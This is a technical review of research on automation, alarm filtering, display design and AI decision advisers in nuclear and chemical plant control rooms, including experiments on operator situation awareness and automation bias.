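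That leaves very little evidence about professionals, but it does not show that they are immune. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each study by whether the differences between them were statistically significant, so a small study with no significant differences counted as showing no relation, even if its participants did somewhat worse with more automation.

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

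*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators. Eight crews at Halden used software that helped them carry out written procedures. Each crew used all four of the software's settings, which ranged from manual execution to a high degree of automation.

The crews first tested the plant's pressure relief valves, and one stuck open. The software could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The operators were supposed to block the line by closing another valve on it. Later, another disturbance and then a reactor trip brought the relief system back into use, with the faulty valve still in it.

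Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, while workload and the handling of the stuck valve did not measurably change. If the lumberjack effect had applied, crews with the most automation would have known least about the plant and handled the fault worst. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

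Their 2018 presentation describes a similar experiment at a simulator run by the French utility EDF. Procedures with more automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers, and each worked alone.

### Which objections hold

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment varied the automation of the procedure software, but the failure was in a valve. The software gave no wrong instruction. Mica Endsley, who developed the method of freezing a simulation to question operators, disagreed, arguing that failures like the stuck valve are representative of what happens with real automation.

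Endsley is right that the situation was realistic, but the objection still holds. When software stops because a valve has failed, the operators at least know that they have work to do. In the student experiments, a diagnostic aid that became unavailable did much less harm than one that gave a wrong diagnosis. We can therefore infer little from the Halden result about a crew whose software reports that an open valve is shut.

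The objection to the measure of situation awareness is also sound. After each scenario, operators rated how important various measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts'. As Wickens and colleagues point out, someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that operators may not have worked out what mattered until the end of the scenario. Freezing the simulation to question operators would have interrupted their work, but O'Hara and colleagues had done it at the same laboratory. The reported rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence that automation helped the crews follow what the plant was doing.

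A third criticism is that the experiment did not measure routine work, so it could not test the whole trade-off. But the model separately predicts harm after the failure, and this criticism does not explain why the experiment found none.

Endsley also argued that a stuck valve could hardly surprise crews who had met one in an earlier scenario. People often do much better the second time, as the warned students did in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. But repetition did not make the Halden task trivial, since some crews never found the solution and others found it late. Endsley further suggested that the operators had no competing tasks, but they also had to deal with other disturbances in the scenario.

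The operators' ratings support the lumberjack effect. As the degree of automation rose, they reported more difficulty working with the software and more trouble staying involved in the task. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. The ratings may partly reflect the operators' unfamiliarity with the software, but the same may be true of the Loviisa operators' ratings of alarm filters, so someone who cites operators' opinions in favour of filtering can't consistently dismiss them here.

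Finally, eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. To address this, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They still found no effect on response time or task performance, and calculated that the larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The extra scenarios made the averages more precise but did not add any crews facing their first failure.

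Despite these objections, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion that automating a procedure did not noticeably impair crews' handling of a plant fault while the software was working correctly. The lumberjack effect may still apply when the software is wrong, but neither side has properly tested this with nuclear crews.

### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute turned partly on what "automation failure" means. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that experimenters often define it too narrowly, as an unexplained loss of an automatic function. They used aviation accidents to develop a taxonomy with three kinds of failure caused by automation:

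| Kind of failure | What happens | Example from process control |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | One automatic function stops or has a fault of its own | A level controller loses power |
| Systemic | Connected parts work together badly, often because of a wrong input | A false status flag suppresses a pump's low-flow alarm |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design misleads operators or hides what the automation is doing | A controller changes mode without a clear indication |

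A separate group covers human and organisational mistakes, such as switching automation off by accident or training operators badly.

The leaking tank, whose controller hides the leak by working as designed, is also a systemic failure. An experiment that only switches controllers off would miss both this case and the suppressed pump alarm, so the taxonomy could help researchers choose more realistic scenarios.

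The boundaries are less clear for diagnostic software. A wrong diagnosis could count as an elementary failure because the software malfunctioned, or as an interaction breakdown because it misled the operator. If a bad sensor caused it, it could also be systemic.

In response, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification based on whether a task depends on skill, rules or knowledge. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the concept of automation failure as the boundary of the system expands. If the system includes the sensors, the operators and the company's training, almost any accident counts as an automation failure.

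*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), another reply, argues that human factors specialists should mainly specify how an interface shows what the automation is doing, including when the automation works as designed but still contributes to an accident. This advice is useful for the leaking tank, where operators need to see how hard the controller is working. It is less useful when the interface itself receives a false signal, as with the pump's status flag.

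Under the taxonomy, Jamieson and Skraaning can call their stuck valve a realistic automation failure because it stopped the software from continuing. But a broader definition cannot settle their disagreement with Wickens and colleagues, because crews may cope well with software that stops but badly with software that gives false information, even if both count as failures.

### What six or eight crews can show

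Studies with few crews are good at finding large effects and practical problems. Six crews were enough to show that operators stop scrolling through alarm lists when they are busy, and designers can act on that without a precise percentage. Having each crew try every condition also helps, because a strong crew then raises every alarm system's scores equally.

Such studies are much worse at showing that a risk is small. If a suppression rule hides a fault so that one crew in five would miss it, a study of six crews would still have no misses 26 per cent of the time, and a study of eight crews 17 per cent of the time. When none of six crews misses the fault, the true miss rate could be as high as 39 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

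Comparing two designs requires even more crews. If the difference between crews with and without an aid were as large as the one Manzey and colleagues found between students (43 against 7 per cent), researchers would need about 44 crews, 22 in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. As with the students, testing the same few crews repeatedly would not substitute for testing more crews.

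Several plants could share the work by adding the same scenario to their regular simulator training. Half the crews would use a filter that hid one important alarm, and half would see every alarm. The researchers would also need a version of the scenario in which the filter worked correctly, so that they could measure its benefits as well as its harm. Crews would have to keep the scenario secret from colleagues who had not yet taken part, which may be harder to arrange than the simulator time.

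## Access to raw data and the design of displays

The Loviisa crews did about as well with heavily filtered alarms as with unfiltered ones, partly because they could also watch the plant on other displays. Raw data may therefore make up for an alarm that a filter hides. But operators still have to notice the change in the data, and whether they do depends on how the displays present the data and how much effort it takes to reach.

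### How operators watch a quiet plant

In *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (1996) tested the common view that monitoring a plant in normal operation is a vigilance task, like a guard watching a screen for movement. They observed and interviewed 27 operators at two power plants for more than 200 hours. According to Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, both were Canadian nuclear plants. One had almost only hard-wired instruments, and the other had slightly more computer displays.

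Operators at both plants kept changing what the control room showed them. They removed meaningless changes from the displays, made important information stand out and created information that the designers had not planned, for example by making their own reminders and tightening alarm settings to follow a trend. Roth calls this "finishing the design". Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) report in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* that the main difficulty was finding the relevant signals against a noisy background. According to a review for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the team's reasons for the noise included that some of a plant's thousands of components are always out of service, and that many displays show a value without showing what it should be, so operators have to remember the correct value.

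An operator who suspected the leaking tank's valve could set a temporary alarm at 48 per cent open, and it would sound on the fifth day. Software that manages the alarm list might well suppress this alarm or rank it last, because nobody has recorded a serious consequence for it. Plants also have good reason to restrict changes to alarm limits. As a compromise, they could let operators add personal alerts that leave the permanent alarms unchanged, bypass the filter, and show who set them and when they expire. The field studies suggest that operators would use such alerts, but did not test whether the alerts would help them catch more faults.

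Operators who monitor actively also have to check the right instrument. Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, observed five groups of operators at a Brazilian nuclear plant for about 24 hours. During a start-up, a field operator on his rounds noticed that an auxiliary tank was leaking and phoned the control room. A low level in this tank could have shut down the reactor, but the tank had no alarm window for it, and the only level reading was a strip chart on an auxiliary panel. An operator told the supervisor, "The water is going down! Nobody knows from where!" This leak was easier to detect than the one in the example, because the tank's level was falling.

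### Available data and visible data

Old wall panels showed nearly all available data at once, with each item always in the same place. A computer-based control room may have thousands of display pages but only a few screens, so most of its data are out of sight at any moment, although operators can call them up. Researchers call this the keyhole effect.

*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* (1998) describes about 88 hours of observation in a more modern plant. Its 11 operators needed more knowledge of the interface, as distinct from the plant. The NRC review summarises the change as a move from monitoring with the eyes to monitoring with the hands. Operators could choose the time span, range and format of every trend, but they usually picked a few displays that gave a good overview and left them up.

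The NRC's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety* (2002) found that having to call up displays can harm performance, either by taking operators' attention away from the plant or because operators skip this step and work without the data. Some operators skipped it even when they were not busy, perhaps because they did not know where the information was or how to set up the display. The study drew on interviews, visits to seven facilities and two simulator studies, so it is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they occur.

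In the earlier model of rational checking, the best interval between checks is proportional to the square root of the time one check takes. If opening and comparing several screens takes two minutes and glancing at an always-visible display takes six seconds, then by this estimate the best interval is about 4.5 times as long with the separate screens.

| Alarm system and type of check | Best interval | Unannounced faults not found within an hour |
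|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, two minutes | 8.2 hours | 88% |
| Unfiltered, six seconds | 1.8 hours | 45% |
| Filtered, two minutes | 3.7 hours | 73% |
| Filtered, six seconds | 49 minutes | 0% |

The model assumes that operators know how often the alarm system misses a fault and that they detect any fault present whenever they look, so real operators would do worse than it predicts. Still, it suggests that plants should make more of their data visible when they filter alarms more heavily.

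More screens would help, because operators could reserve some for overviews and trends. According to the NRC study, operators in difficult situations often prefer instruments with a fixed place, as the Loviisa crews did when they turned to their alarm tiles in the NRC experiment. Designers can also put more data on each page. Such pages look crowded at first, but the study cites evidence that operators can come to like them and work well with them.

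### Trends and overviews

A number on a plant diagram shows only the present value. If the leaking tank's valve is 48.7 per cent open on the third day, an operator will notice something odd only by remembering that it used to be 50 per cent open. A trend plot shows earlier values, but only for the period it covers. The week-long plot that reveals the leak compresses a ten-minute surge into a thin spike, so a display meant to reveal both needs two time spans.

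An overview display shows the main measurements of a whole unit on one screen. Most overview displays imitate engineering drawings, with numbers beside the pipes and vessels. In *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays*, Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues (2010) compared this kind with one that showed the same variables as small gauges arranged by function. Each gauge marked the normal range and the alarm limits, so an operator could see how close a value was to a limit and how quickly it was approaching.

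Eighteen professional operators from two refineries used both displays. They watched recordings of simulated upsets and called out changes while matching pictures of flags, a task meant to keep them as busy as they would be at work. At two pauses in each recording, they answered questions such as whether a flow was normal, abnormal or in alarm.

| Measure | Schematic display | Functional display |
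|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 11.9% | 28.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 56.4% | 62.8% |

The functional display more than doubled the operators' detection of changes, even though they had much more experience with schematic displays. They matched as many flags with either display, so they did not detect more changes by neglecting the flag-matching task. Even with the functional display, however, they failed to report over 70 per cent of the changes. The gain was also smaller in complex upsets, where Tharanathan and colleagues think the gauges may have become visually overwhelming. Operators credited the display's shapes for the improvement, but its layout was also different, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of shapes and layout.

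The result is encouraging for weak signals, but indirect. The detection score combines weak signals, meaning measurements that left their normal range without reaching an alarm limit, with alarms that became more serious. It also counts only real changes, so it does not show whether operators called out more harmless ones too.

Displays can also give operators an overview of the alarms. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* (2014) reports a trial with 45 operators at Sasol's synthetic fuel plants in South Africa. The operators handled six simulated alarm floods and had to name the equipment in trouble, the key alarms and the underlying condition. One display was an ordinary alarm list. Two others added an overview of alarms by plant area, and one of these overviews placed the alarms along a time axis.

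The floods averaged 110 alarms in ten minutes, but only about 30 of these were different alarms. Deadbands and delays could therefore have removed up to three quarters of the total by suppressing repeats, but the rest would still have been three times the usual threshold for a flood. This supports the trial's premise that operators need better displays as well as better filters.

Operators scored higher if they used the overview to choose one area and then read only that area's alarms. This helped more with the time-based display than with the ordinary list. Many went back to reading the full list, even though a two-hour training session had shown them the better method. Some believed they did better with the full list because they were aware of fewer alarms and did not know what they had missed. The link between method and score is a correlation, so more capable operators may simply have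 chosen the better method.

In a later three-month pilot at two consoles, all the operators at one and half of those at the other chose the time-based display for their normal work. Sasol then adopted it as a Honeywell product. Two of the account's four writers worked for Sasol or Honeywell during the trial. The display does not help with a fault that triggers no alarm.

### Displays of physical balances

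Ecological displays show the physical relations that a normally working plant must obey, such as conservation of mass and energy. The designer starts from the equipment's purpose and the laws that govern it, then looks for shapes that make a violation easy to see.

For the leaking tank, the display could draw the inflow as a horizontal bar and the outflow as another below it, with a line joining their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should be steady. When more flows in than out, the line leans and the level should rise. With the leak, the line leans but the level stays still, which cannot happen in an intact tank. If 100 cubic metres an hour makes a bar 20 centimetres long, the bars differ in length by 5 millimetres after three days and 12 millimetres after a week.

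The display can also calculate the flow that is unaccounted for. If *A* is the area of the tank's floor and *h* the level, then:

unaccounted flow = inflow − outflow − *A*·d*h*/d*t*

The last term prevents a filling tank from looking like a leak. Adding up the unaccounted flow over time gives the total volume lost, which grows faster than the leak.

| Time since the leak began | Leak (m³/h) | Valve opening | Volume lost | Apparent loss from a meter error of 1 m³/h |
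|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9 | 49.6% | 10 m³ | 24 m³ |
| 3 days | 2.6 | 48.7% | 93 m³ | 72 m³ |
| 7 days | 6.0 | 47.0% | 504 m³ | 168 m³ |

If one flow meter is wrong by 1 per cent, the false loss exceeds the real one for more than two days. Engineers can measure the meters' usual error while the tank is known to be sound, then subtract it from later readings. But if they measure the error again every week, they will subtract the leak too, as an adaptive baseline absorbs a slow drift.

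A balance also cannot distinguish a leak from a faulty meter. The NRC review gives a similar example from a display that draws eight nuclear safety measurements as an octagon. When the water level in the pressuriser falls from 60 to 40 per cent, one corner moves inwards. The shape is the same whether the cause is a leak, a failure of the level control or a failed instrument.

A display of mass and energy balances can reveal a fault that nobody foresaw. It would show an open drain or a valve that sends liquid to the wrong place, and it would have been useful at Milford Haven and Texas City. But it would not reveal a fault that leaves mass and energy unchanged, such as a crack that has not yet leaked.

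### Ecological displays with licensed operators

Much of the early research on such displays used simple systems and inexperienced participants, a weakness criticized in the NRC review. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) therefore tested the displays in Halden's boiling-water reactor simulator, with six licensed crews from a plant identical to the simulated one. The new displays covered only the turbine side, including its mass and energy balances, so the results concern the six turbine operators.

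Lau and colleagues compared the ecological displays with computer versions of the plant's original panels and with an improved version of those, which added small trend graphs and some graphics. The alarm displays were the same throughout. Each crew worked through six scenarios, using each type of display once for a disturbance that the plant's procedures covered and once for one that they did not. The researchers scored the five to ten minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it. An expert gave the operators points for actions on a list drawn up in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores for how demanding the operators had found the work.

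| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance covered by procedures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Unanticipated disturbance | Ecological displays clearly better | No clear difference |

Chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in fifty (*F*(2, 9) = 6.08, *p* = 0.02), and the pattern accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores. The type of display made no significant difference to scores averaged over all conditions.

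The benefit appeared only when operators had neither an alarm nor a procedure, as happens when a filter hides the first sign of an unfamiliar fault. In the earlier formula for detection, this benefit would raise *m*, the chance that the operator notices an unannounced fault. However, the theory behind ecological displays also predicts a benefit after the alarm, when operators have to solve the problem, and none appeared. Each display's average for unanticipated events before the alarm comes from only six operators with one scenario each. The expert could presumably see which display the operators were using. The scores also measure how well operators carried out the listed actions, not the share of faults they detected.

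### Showing what the automation is doing

The leaking tank's controller hides the leak by compensating for it, so another solution is to display the compensation. Automation transparency means showing an automatic system's responsibilities, goals and effects in the interface. For the tank, the valve display could mark the valve's usual position at the present throughput, so that operators would see the valve at 47 per cent beside a mark at 50.

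*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on automation transparency with licensed crews on a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of controllers, interlocks, protections and other automation of individual components. In the third, where software carried out the steps of operating procedures and had its own dedicated displays, transparency did not improve performance.

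The tank's controller is the kind of automation for which transparency helped, but it is not clear why the third experiment had a different result. Software that runs a procedure may be harder to follow than a controller that moves one valve, or a dedicated display may give operators one more place to look. These explanations require different remedies, but the experiments cannot distinguish between them because both the automation and the form of the display changed. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers against assuming that the principle extends to software agents.

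New displays can also free operators to look at the plant. The NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002) followed crews from the Swiss nuclear plant Beznau as they trained with computer-based procedures, a new alarm system and graphic displays. Previously, the supervisor read the emergency procedure aloud and the other operators called out the readings he needed. With the new system he saw the readings himself, so his colleagues could monitor more widely and check his view of the plant independently. The crews liked the system and had less work, but they now had to make a deliberate effort to tell one another what they saw. The study had no comparison group, so it shows how such a check could work but does not measure how many more errors it catches.

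### When more data make detection harder

Extra data can hide a weak signal as easily as extra alarms can. Suppose an overview shows trends for 200 valves, and each has a 1 per cent chance in any week of drifting by 3 points for a harmless reason, such as wear or a change in pressure. Operators would see about two harmless drifts a week. If a real leak occurs once in ten years, that is about a thousand harmless drifts per leak, and operators would soon stop investigating them. A discrepancy in a mass balance has fewer harmless explanations, so displaying the balance is a better use of the space than displaying 200 trends, although it provides less raw data.

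Calculated values can also mislead operators. The NRC review describes a display that averages readings from several wide-range instruments. Showing the average to one or more decimal places can make it look as accurate as a reading from a more precise instrument. Averaging also hides disagreement between the instruments, which may be the only sign that one has failed. Operators therefore need quick access to the individual readings.

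An operator may open a reading and still not take it in, as some of the AutoCAMS students did. According to the NRC review, people also tend to discount or reinterpret a symptom that does not fit their picture of the plant, as the crew at Marshall did with the low pressure. A balance display may work better than separate numbers here because the operator does not have to work out that the readings conflict, but Lau and colleagues did not test it against a confident wrong diagnosis.

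### Which designs have evidence for weak signals

| Design | Support | Relevance to weak signals |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological display | Lau and colleagues: six crews did better before the first alarm in unanticipated events | Direct, for deviations that develop within minutes |
| Overview with normal ranges and limits | Tharanathan and colleagues: 18 operators detected more changes | Partial, because the score includes changes in active alarms |
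| Visible controller activity | Skraaning and Jamieson: benefits in two crew experiments | Plausible for faults that a controller masks |
| Alarm overview by plant area | Chemical Processing: higher scores for operators who used it well | None until an alarm sounds |
| Permanently visible long trends | Field studies and the cost of opening screens | Argument only |
| Alerts set by operators | Field studies | Argument only |

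None of these experiments included a drift that lasted for days, which is when the leaking tank is hardest to detect. Operators work in shifts and none of them watches such a drift from beginning to end, so researchers could start a half-hour session on the third day of a leak, with the earlier readings already stored, and count how many operators find it. Half the participants would have the balance displayed throughout, and half would have to open it. Sessions without a leak would show how often the same display prompts operators to look for one.

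## AI advisers in control rooms: experiments and first deployments

Even with a good display, operators must recognise a fault and decide how to respond. AI advisers identify the fault and recommend a response, which the operator can accept or reject.

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested such an adviser with 48 volunteers at a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were chemical engineering students with no experience as operators, so this is an early result. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, whose software runs the adviser's main model.

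### An adviser built for three faults

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. Twenty-three participants worked with an alarm list and on-screen procedures. The other 25 had the same displays plus a box with the adviser's suggestions. Everyone faced three faults:

| Fault | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. The methanol tank's pressure controller fails and nitrogen stops flowing in | Set the nitrogen flow by hand |
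| 2. The main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power until it takes over |
| 3. A temperature controller in the heat-recovery section fails | Call the supervisor, who sends someone to fix it, and keep the reactor from overheating meanwhile |

The core of the adviser is an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links measurements, possible faults, decisions and the cost of each outcome. It looks for readings that rarely occur together. For two readings *e*₁ and *e*₂, the conflict between them is:

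conflict = ln[ P(*e*₁)·P(*e*₂) / P(*e*₁ and *e*₂) ]

Suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 90 per cent of the time, and the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, nearly always because an operator has set it by hand. If automatic mode and low flow were independent, they would coincide 4.5 per cent of the time. If they actually coincide only 0.1 per cent of the time, the conflict is 3.8, and any value above zero suggests a fault. The adviser then adds a possible controller failure to the evidence. If the controller fails 0.1 per cent of the time, and such a failure causes 90 per cent of the coincidences, the conflict drops to −3.0. The adviser reports the failure because it explains the readings. Because this check compares readings with one another, it can find a fault before any measurement reaches an alarm limit.

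The adviser chooses a response by predicting the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and looking for the actions with the lowest expected cost. The influence diagram works with ranges, so for the first fault it recommends a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), narrows this to 5.6. If the second program's figure falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. This prevents the less transparent program from overriding the influence diagram, but it does not protect against an incorrect range.

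Mietkiewicz and colleagues built the adviser around these three faults. They used a separate model for the third because modelling the whole plant was not feasible. The experiment therefore measures how much an adviser helps with faults its designers anticipated.

### Faster reactions, with and without an alarm

Reaction time ran from the start of the fault until the participant switched the relevant controller to manual.

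| Fault | Without the adviser | With the adviser | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | below 0.01 |
| 2 | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | below 0.01 |
| 3 | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | 0.14 |

The adviser saved participants about three minutes on each of the first two faults. On the second fault, participants with the adviser also took the main corrective action much sooner, after 155 seconds instead of 361. On the first fault, they took it after 259 seconds instead of 339, a difference that could be due to chance.

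Reaction times varied widely among participants with the adviser. For the first fault, the standard deviation was 131 seconds, more than the average, so some participants must have reacted very late. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several people did not immediately notice the suggestion during the sessions, which may be one reason for the delays.

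The adviser also combined early alerts, sometimes before any alarm, with advice on what to do. The experiment had no third group that received the alerts without the advice, so it cannot show how much of the three minutes came from each. If most of it came from the early alerts, a plant could get much of the benefit from a better alarm, without the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

### Less understanding, or different questions?

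Participants rated their own situation awareness after each scenario, and the two groups' ratings did not differ. During each scenario, a researcher also tested their awareness by asking three questions aloud and scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The group with the adviser did significantly worse on the first and third questions and on the combined score. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied too much on the adviser.

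The first two questions differed between the groups, however. People without the adviser had to say which of two alarms to check first and why, while those with it had to say what the adviser was about. The group with the adviser also heard the first question as early as the second minute, while most other participants heard it at about the sixth. A lower score on that question may therefore reflect the question or its timing.

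The third question, which asked what would change in the plant after the participant's action and why, is better evidence because it was worded the same way for both groups. People who had followed a recommendation apparently found this harder to explain than people who had worked through a procedure. The researchers scoring the answers could presumably tell who had the adviser, so even this result needs to be repeated with blind scoring.

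Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed 47 participants from the same experiment. They report increased situation awareness in the abstract but warn in the introduction that the adviser may reduce it. The data do not seem to support a confident statement either way.

The effect on workload is also weaker than the study's conclusions suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the adviser reduced workload, but only frustration ratings were lower. Ratings of overall workload, mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ. Heart rate was slightly lower, but this result was borderline, came from 31 people and was not adjusted for each person's normal heart rate.

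### Four control rooms compared

The 48 participants appear to be half of a larger experiment. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports on 92 people in four groups who faced the same faults. The first group had paper procedures and an alarm list entirely in white. The second had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus the adviser.

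The 2024 paper mainly reports how well participants felt each tool supported them. The group with white alarms gave average ratings of 2.2 to 2.8 out of 5 for help in telling important alarms from unimportant ones, compared with 4.1 to 4.4 for the second group. This difference is unsurprising because the white list gave no such help. Ratings of the procedures did not differ significantly between the third and fourth groups.

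Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, looked at what 87 of the participants did. Colouring the alarms made little difference during the two easier faults. During the third, which set off an alarm flood, significantly fewer participants with coloured alarms let the reactor overheat (*p* = 0.034). Colouring doesn't remove any alarms, so this result supports ranking them but doesn't show whether suppressing them would be safe.

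In the first two scenarios, participants with the adviser had fewer alarms to deal with than those with only on-screen procedures. The adviser did not hide any alarms, so participants had probably corrected the faults before more alarms could sound.

With the second fault, the adviser also led to less serious consequences in the tank (*p* = 0.004). But the share of people who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly between the groups for any of the three faults. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It showed that the adviser made people faster, but not whether it made them more likely to succeed.

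### Speed did not predict success

In the 2025 analysis, Amazu and colleagues also examined which kinds of behaviour predict a failure, using records that a real control system could keep, such as how many alarms were active and how many process screens the operator opened. Their better model, a Bayesian network, classified 89.5 per cent of runs correctly but missed about 22 per cent of the failures. Because only 28 per cent of the runs ended in failure, predicting success every time would have been right 72 per cent of the time.

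The number of alarms was the best predictor, followed by the scenario. But the count covers the whole run, and a plant that is getting out of control sets off more alarms, which makes the result less useful. A supervisor would want to know whether the first few minutes of a run predict a failure that can still be prevented.

The adviser's clearest benefit was faster reactions, but reaction time did not help predict failure. Switching a controller to manual two minutes sooner helps only if the operator needs those minutes, and participants rarely failed with the first fault however they worked.

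In a second model, a logistic regression, opening more process screens was associated with fewer failures. This fits the idea that operators do better when they look at the plant itself. Amazu and colleagues, however, had treated opening many screens as a possible sign of poor awareness, because the tasks required only one. Given these conflicting interpretations, a plant should not use this count to judge its operators without more evidence.

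The two models also disagree about which control room works best during an alarm flood.

| Estimated chance of success with the third fault | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, white alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, coloured alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, coloured alarms | 36% | 43% |
| On-screen procedures, coloured alarms, AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

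Amazu and colleagues conclude from the first model that paper procedures with coloured alarms were best in the hardest scenario. The second model ranks the adviser first, but partly because of how they set it up. It appears to treat the groups as a scale from 1 to 4, which assumes that each added tool changes the odds of success by the same factor. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a control room setup.

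### When people ignored the adviser

Amazu and colleagues also reported problems other than over-reliance. Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the adviser, and some used the adviser only when they were running out of time. Some who tried to follow both thought the two conflicted, lost trust in the adviser and stopped using it. Others followed the adviser but skipped crucial steps.

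The adviser's instructions were shorter than the written procedures because they left out steps the situation did not require. An operator comparing the two lists can't easily tell whether a missing step is unnecessary or was left out by mistake. Marking the recommended steps within the full procedure would show which steps the adviser had left out.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that software delay its suggestions and that operators rely on their own judgement first. This should encourage independent diagnosis, but operators could lose the early alert. A possible compromise is for the software to announce at once that something is wrong, but withhold the suspected cause until the operator has entered their own or asked for help.

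### No test of wrong advice

None of the scenarios included deliberately wrong advice from the adviser, so the experiment did not test automation bias, though participants may have relied heavily on the adviser.

The adviser made one mistake on its own. When the main nitrogen supply failed, it first diagnosed a control valve fault, because the evidence fitted both causes. When the flow was still too low ten seconds later, the adviser changed its diagnosis. Its first recommendation for the third fault also failed to solve the problem, and it then told the participant to call the supervisor. The ability to revise a diagnosis is useful, but it meant participants did not have to find the mistake themselves.

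In an inexpensive follow-up, researchers could prevent the adviser from revising its diagnosis of the second fault and count how many people notice that the nitrogen flow has not recovered. A comparison group without the adviser would show how many people miss the problem on their own.

Medicine offers better tests of wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 per cent with a language model. But when a physician's own answer was right and the model's advice was wrong, the physician kept that answer only 64.6 per cent of the time. The other 35 per cent were commission errors, a rate within the wide range found in the AutoCAMS experiments.

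Citations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right:

| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, advice right: accepted the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, advice wrong: rejected the advice | 92% | 35% |

If the citations caused these differences, they add 43 percentage points to the benefit of right advice and 57 to the harm of wrong advice. Citations would then improve decisions overall only if cases in which good advice can correct a mistake are at least 1.3 times as common as cases in which bad advice can cause one. That is probably true of routine faults in a plant, but it may not be true of an unfamiliar fault that an experienced operator can diagnose better than the software can. The comparison is not conclusive, because advice with a citation may have concerned different kinds of questions from advice without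 one.

An AI adviser in a control room could cite a procedure, a maintenance record or a past incident to support a diagnosis. Operators would need to check both that the source exists and that it supports the diagnosis, which takes time during an upset.

Some medical research has found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7 per cent of cases. The pathologists tended to keep their first assessment when the AI contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. Having already formed an opinion may have protected them from wrong advice but also reduced the benefit of right advice. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though the study had too few cases to detect a modest effect.

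Process researchers could copy the design of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025). Participants judged 12 emergency cases: three without AI, three with AI-organised information, and six with both information and recommendations. Three of the 12 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Comparing these conditions separates the value of presenting information well from the value of advice, which the formaldehyde experiment could not do. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) examined explanations and accuracy in a task closer to process monitoring, where AI helps people diagnose anomalies.

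Researchers studying language models that explain what an automatic system is doing have so far examined the text more than its effect on readers. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) documents explanations that were well written but wrong. Its central assumption is that such explanations would mislead an operator, but the paper states that this was not tested with people.

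Good software performance and brief user training are not enough to ensure safety, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The researchers want organisations to test people and algorithms together, including when the algorithm performs badly. For a control room, that means testing crews with some deliberately wrong diagnoses before the software goes into service.

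### The first installations

Suppliers are introducing AI tools without waiting for such tests. By June 2026, Honeywell's Experion Cognition had reached the proof-of-concept stage at the petrochemical company Borouge's site in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates. By September, the software company ControlRooms was offering AI agents for troubleshooting, and by October AI had entered nuclear training simulators.

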